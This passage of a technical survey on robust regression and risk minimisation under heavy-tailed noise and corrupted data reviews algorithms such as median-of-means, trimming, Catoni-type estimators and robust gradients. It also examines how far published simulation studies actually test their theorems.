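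Without any condition on the inputs, the coefficients may be impossible to estimate, as with a policy type that never appears in the sample. Prediction is still possible if the response itself, and not just the noise, satisfies $\mathbb E[|Y|^p\mid Z]\le v_p$. Tajdini and colleagues then prune the responses directly, with no initial fit and no repetition, because this assumption also limits the size of the signal. They apply a finite-variance prediction routine and clip its predictions to the pruning threshold. For $n\ge2h$, the root mean square distance between the predictions and $\langle w^*,Z\rangle$ is at most of order

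$$v_p^{1/p}\Big(\frac{h\log(n/h)+\log(1/\delta)}n\Big)^{(p-1)/p}.$$

The factor $\log(n/h)$ comes from the finite-variance routine, and it is not known whether this factor can be removed. In the example it raises the error from 0.11 to 0.19. The constants are much smaller than in the theorem for coefficients, but predicting zero for everyone already has an error of at most $v_p^{1/p}$. With the theorem's factor of $\sqrt{514}$, the bound is smaller than that only with at least about 1.5 million observations, even if the routine adds nothing to the constant.

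## Computation and simulation results

Least squares minimises a convex function by solving one linear system. Robust methods are harder to compute. The chained estimator of Bartl and Mendelson has no feasible algorithm, and the pruning method for noise without a variance is efficient only if its inner routine is. For most other methods, authors run iterative schemes that may not reach the minimiser in the theorems. In simulations these schemes usually beat ordinary ERM when tails are heavy or data are corrupted, but the theorems do not apply to the data in most of these tests.

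### Why a robust risk estimate is not convex

Unlike an average, a median of convex functions need not be convex. Suppose the insurer has three claims, 0, 1 and 10, and estimates the squared-loss risk of a constant prediction $c$ by the median of $c^2$, $(c-1)^2$ and $(c-10)^2$. This median has its lowest value, 0.25, at $c=0.5$, and a second local minimum of 20.25 at $c=5.5$. Gradient descent that starts at $c=6$ ends at 5.5.

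Catoni's estimate $\hat\mu_w$ of the risk of a predictor with parameters $w$ has a milder form of the problem. Fang and colleagues differentiate the equation that defines it and obtain

$$\nabla\hat\mu_w=\sum_{i=1}^n\nu_i\,\nabla f_w(X_i),\qquad \nu_i=\frac{\phi'\big(\alpha(f_w(X_i)-\hat\mu_w)\big)}{\sum_j\phi'\big(\alpha(f_w(X_j)-\hat\mu_w)\big)} .$$

The gradient is a weighted average of the individual gradients, in which losses far above the estimate get little weight. Under squared loss, an observation with a large residual $r$ has a gradient proportional to $r$ and a weight roughly proportional to $\phi'(\alpha r^2)$. Their product grows with $r$ until $\alpha r^2$ is about 1.8, then falls towards zero, so observations beyond that point add negative curvature.

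With $n=10{,}000$, $v=1$ and $\alpha=\sqrt{2/(nv)}$, the turning point is a squared residual of about 128. Few squared residuals exceed it when the fit is good, so the estimate is almost convex near the best parameters. At a poor starting point, many may exceed it.

### Steps on the median block and refits after trimming

Lecué and Lerasle take each gradient step on the block with the median loss difference. Each step uses only $n/K$ observations, so it needs little computation but is noisy. When the data are corrupted, the blocks must be short for most of them to be clean. If a fraction $\eta$ of the observations is corrupted at random, a block of $m$ observations is clean with probability $(1-\eta)^m$. For $\eta=5\%$, this probability exceeds one half only up to $m=13$, so each step can use at most 13 observations, whatever the sample size.

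Oliveira and Resende use all the observations that remain after trimming, about 90% of the data at 5% corruption, for either gradient steps or least-squares refits.

The experiments compared two rounds of refitting with 1,000 gradient steps on regressions with 20 coefficients, for 16 combinations of sample size, corruption level and noise. Refitting had the smaller mean error in 13 of them. With 360 observations, 5% corruption and Gaussian noise, its mean error was 0.31, against 0.73 for the gradient version. The gradient version's errors also had ten times the standard deviation, which suggests that some runs stopped at poor solutions.

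Refitting did worse than the gradient version in three of the four cases with 120 observations and 20% corruption. Oliveira and Resende attribute its worse results to heavy-tailed noise, but the largest gap in their table is under Gaussian noise, where the mean error was 2.44 for refitting and 1.49 for the gradient version. They used the gradient version in their main experiments because it is closer to the median-of-means algorithm.

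### Robust averages of gradients

Another approach leaves the risk alone and estimates its gradient robustly. At each step the algorithm computes the gradient of every observation's loss, replaces the average of each coordinate by a robust mean, and moves the parameters in the resulting direction. In linear regression with squared loss, the gradient for one observation is

$$2\,Z_iZ_i^\top(w-w^*)-2\,\xi_iZ_i .$$

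As in pairwise comparisons, the noise enters linearly, so the gradient can have a finite variance when the noise has only two moments.

Coordinate-wise robust gradients go back to Holland and Ikeda (2019), whose analysis requires finite variances. Fang and colleagues extend it to gradients with only a $p$-th moment, using Catoni-type means. For a strongly convex risk, the parameters approach the optimum at a geometric rate until the error is of order

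$$\sqrt h\,\Big(\frac{h\log n+\log(1/\delta)}n\Big)^{(p-1)/p}$$

in linear regression with bounded inputs. This exceeds the optimal error for $h$ coefficients by a factor of $\sqrt h$ and a logarithm. The theorem also misplaces a square root. As printed, each step shrinks the error by the factor $1-\sqrt b$, where $b$ depends on the step size and the curvature, but the proof gives $\sqrt{1-b}$. At $b=0.01$, the error halves in about 138 steps instead of 7.

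A robust gradient is usually not the gradient of any fixed function, so the analysis has to follow the iterates. The iterates depend on the data, so a bound for one fixed $w$ does not cover them. One solution is to use a fresh batch of data at each step. *Two-Stage Robust Sparse Gradient Methods for Regression Under Heavy-Tailed Designs* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attributes this approach to Prasad and co-authors (2020), whose theorem needs four moments of the inputs and two of the noise. Because the method takes about $\log n$ steps, each batch holds about $n/\log n$ observations, or about 1,100 when $n = 10{,}000$.

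The two-stage method of Zhou and colleagues splits less of the data. It is for sparse regression, where only $s$ of the $h$ coefficients are nonzero. It estimates each coordinate of the gradient by a median of means. After each step, it keeps the largest coefficients, a number of order $s$, and sets the others to zero.

1. On the first part of the data, take about $\log n$ steps, reusing the same observations, with about $s\log h$ blocks. The aim is only to come near $w^*$.
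2. Divide the second part into about $\log s$ fresh batches and take one step on each, with about $\log h$ blocks.

Far from $w^*$, the term with $Z_iZ_i^\top$ dominates the gradient, so heavy-tailed inputs are the main difficulty. Close to $w^*$ that term fades and the noise sets the final error, which is of order

$$\sqrt s\,\Big(\frac{\log s\,\log h}n\Big)^{(p-1)/p}$$

if the noise has a $p$-th moment. The inputs need slightly more than two moments. Zhou and colleagues also prove a lower bound on how accurately any method can estimate the input-dependent part of the gradient. The bound decays more slowly in $n$ when the inputs have fewer than four moments.

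### Weighting observations by their losses

Computing a robust mean for every coordinate takes a lot of computation in large models. Fang and colleagues therefore propose descending along $\nabla\hat\mu_w$, the weighted average of gradients above. They solve one equation per step, for $\hat\mu_w$, instead of one per parameter.

Their faster version, double-weighted gradient descent, does not solve even that equation. It updates the risk estimate with the same weights,

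$$\hat\mu^{(t+1)}=\hat\mu^{(t)}+\sum_i\nu_i^{(t)}\big(f_{w^{(t+1)}}(X_i)-f_{w^{(t)}}(X_i)\big).$$

In the proof, the error of this running estimate can grow in proportion to the number of steps. The theorem shows that if $\alpha$ is of order $n^{-1/p}$, the algorithm finds a point where the gradient of $\hat\mu_w$ has length of order $(\sqrt h\log n/n)^{1/3}$. For $h=10$ and $n=10{,}000$, this rate is 0.14 before constants. The point may be only a local minimum.

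In tests with small neural networks, the double-weighted method took about 1.3 times as long as ordinary gradient descent. *Supplementary to “Empirical Risk Minimization for Losses without Variance”* reports that it was faster than a robust coordinate descent method, particularly with many parameters. According to the supplement, truncating losses towards zero, as Zhang and Zhou do, is equivalent to using the same weights with $\hat\mu_w$ fixed at 0. Observations with losses near zero then get the most weight, even if the risk is large.

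### The 2015 experiments

Brownlees and colleagues tested their estimator on regression and clustering problems with Pareto noise, shifted to have mean zero. The tail index ranged from 2.01 to 6.01 and $n$ from 50 to 1,000, with 1,000 repetitions of each combination. The regression had five Gaussian inputs with pairwise correlation 0.9. The clustering data came from four equally likely groups in the plane, centred at $(\pm5,\pm5)$. Finding the best centres exactly takes too much computation, so they ran the usual iterative k-means procedure for ordinary ERM and a similar one for Catoni's estimate.

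They report the percentage gain

$$100\times\frac{\text{excess risk of ERM}-\text{excess risk of the Catoni method}}{\text{excess risk of the Catoni method}} ,$$

so a gain of 100% means that ordinary ERM has twice the excess risk.

| Tail index | Regression, $n=50$ | Regression, $n=500$ | Regression, $n=1{,}000$ | Clustering, $n=50$ | Clustering, $n=500$ | Clustering, $n=1{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
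| 2.01 | 3,872.1 | 222.7 | 142.8 | 823.8 | 6,278.9 | 10,684.6 |
| 3.01 | 137.6 | 52.5 | 63.5 | 301.1 | 298.6 | 1,560.2 |
| 4.01 | 30.2 | 15.7 | 15.9 | 73.8 | 20.3 | 13.1 |
| 6.01 | 3.9 | 2.1 | 1.4 | 3.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |

The Catoni method was never worse than ERM, and its advantage was small for tail indices above about 5. At $n=500$, the regression gains of 222.7% and 2.1% correspond to excess risks 69% and 2% lower than ERM's.

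In clustering at index 2.01, the gain increases with the sample size. A rough calculation explains why. Giving an extreme point its own centre forces two of the four groups to share one, which raises the risk by 12.5. It still lowers the average loss on the sample if the point lies more than about $\sqrt{12.5\,n}$ from its group. If the smallest Pareto value is 1, about one sample in seven contains such a point at any $n$ in this range. The average excess risk of ERM therefore hardly falls as $n$ grows, whereas the Catoni method's average excess risk decreases.

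The experiments do not test the 2015 theorems. The theorems require the loss to have a finite variance, which for squared loss means a tail index above 4, but the largest gains all occur at tail indices below 4. The regression theorem also assumes bounded predictions, but the simulations use Gaussian inputs and unrestricted coefficients. The clustering experiment uses the squared distance to the nearest centre as its loss, but the clustering theorem covers the unsquared distance.

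Brownlees and colleagues do not say how they set $\alpha$ in the simulations. The recommended value, $\sqrt{2/(nv)}$, is zero when $v$ is infinite, and setting $\alpha$ to zero gives ordinary ERM. They must therefore have used another rule. Without that rule, the gains at tail indices below 4 are hard to reproduce or to compare with results from a user's own choice of $\alpha$.

### Two kinds of corrupted data

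Oliveira and Resende compared their gradient version of trimming with least squares and the median-of-means algorithm in two settings. Both settings had 20 coefficients, corruption levels from 0 to 40% and 240 trials per configuration.

This design, taken from Lecué and Lerasle's own simulations, favours robust methods. The inputs are Gaussian, and the noise is either Gaussian or follows Student's $t$ with 1, 2 or 4 degrees of freedom. Each corrupted observation has the input $(1,\dots,1)$ and the response 10,000, where the correct prediction is 20. In large samples with independent inputs, 5% corruption moves every least-squares coefficient by about 256.

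Least squares did badly whenever data were corrupted or noise was heavy-tailed. Trimming beat the median of means at intermediate corruption levels. Its lead grew with the sample size, probably because the median of means used short blocks that did not get longer with it. The median of means did better at very low and very high corruption.

Oliveira and Resende helped the median of means by choosing $K$ to minimise the distance to the true coefficients, which no user would know. The trimming method also used the true $\eta$, which a user would not normally know, to discard $\eta n+5$ observations at each end.

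**A setting that favours least squares.** Here 70% of the inputs are zero, and the adversary sets further inputs to zero. Rows with zero input do not affect least squares, which no longer performs worse than the robust methods in most cases. Trimming can make the estimate much worse. At 10% corruption, about 20% of the rows are still informative and every other row has a loss difference of exactly zero, so discarding slightly more than 10% at each end removes most or all of the informative rows.

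The lowest non-zero corruption level in these experiments is 2.5%, several times what the theorems for either estimator allow, so the first setting shows robustness well beyond the guarantees.

### Infinite variance, and a real data set

Fang and colleagues ran regressions with 2,000 observations, up to 32 coefficients and symmetric Pareto noise, repeating each setting 50 times. When the noise was very heavy-tailed, their risk-based method had lower errors than methods that average, trim or robustly estimate the gradients. It also beat a version of Hsu and Sabato's generalised median of means.

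The paper's theorem also does not cover these tests. With squared loss, as in the paper's regression example, the losses in every setting lack the $p$-th moment that the method assumes. When the noise index is 1.5, the squared loss even has an infinite mean. The symmetric noise also makes the problem easier than one would expect from the heavy tails.

The supplement adds experiments with asymmetric noise and up to 80 coefficients. The double-weighted method had the smallest error in all six settings, and adaptive Huber regression had the largest. That ranking may depend on tuning, because the Huber threshold needs $p$ and $v_p$. For the neural networks, the main paper chose the scale by grid search. The double-weighted method showed clear gains for functions of one variable, but for a function of six variables, it and a trimmed loss had similar, large errors because the network approximated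 the function poorly whatever the noise.

Zhou and colleagues measured how the error of their two-stage method shrinks with $n$, using Gaussian inputs and Student's $t$ noise with 1.2 to 6 degrees of freedom. The log-log slopes matched the predicted exponent $-(p-1)/p$ and levelled off near $-0.5$ once the noise had finite variance. These results confirm the method's rate, but the problem allows a faster one because the noise is symmetric and independent of the inputs.

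Another test used heavy-tailed distributions for both inputs and noise, with 800 features. The two-stage method had low errors at most sample sizes, while many runs of the non-robust version of the algorithm ended with very large errors.

The real data set records how 524 cancer cell lines respond to the drug linifanib, with the activity of 697 genes as inputs. The response has a kurtosis of 30, compared with 3 for a Gaussian. Over 100 random splits into training and test data, the two-stage method tended to have the lowest prediction error. Its advantage was clearest over a method that shrinks extreme data before fitting, while its results partly overlapped with those of the lasso and adaptive Huber regression. The 100 splits reuse the same cell lines, so they are weak evidence of how the methods would rank on another drug.

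### Rare failures in a simulation

The theorems can involve very small failure probabilities $\delta$, which are hard to check by simulation because failures are rare. With no failures in 1,000 repetitions, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure probability is 0.3%. It is 1.2% for 240 repetitions and 6% for 50. Directly checking a guarantee at one in a million would take millions of repetitions.

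Averaging the excess risk over repetitions, as in the 2015 tables, does not avoid this difficulty. The excess risk of least squares is roughly $h/n$ times the average squared noise, and the square of a Pareto variable with index 2.01 has index 1.005, so its mean is barely finite. If the smallest value is 1, the noise has a variance of 197, but the sample variance of the 500,000 noise values from 1,000 repetitions at $n=500$ is typically about 10. A simulation of this size therefore tends to understate the expected excess risk of least squares by a factor of about 20, and the 222.7% gain may be far from the true ratio. Medians over repetitions are more stable, but they do not reflect the failures.

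The choice of distribution matters as much as the number of repetitions. A Pareto simulation keeps the distribution fixed, whereas the worst-case distributions in the theory change with $n$ and $\delta$. A more direct test would use Catoni's three-point noise, which made least squares fail on about one dataset in a hundred in the earlier example. A thousand repetitions would contain about ten failures, enough to compare methods at $\delta=1\%$.

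Simulations can show that a bound is loose. The 2025 median-of-means theorem of Høgsgaard and Paudice requires blocks of more than ten million observations at an accuracy of 0.1, while the largest sample in these experiments has about 20,000 observations.
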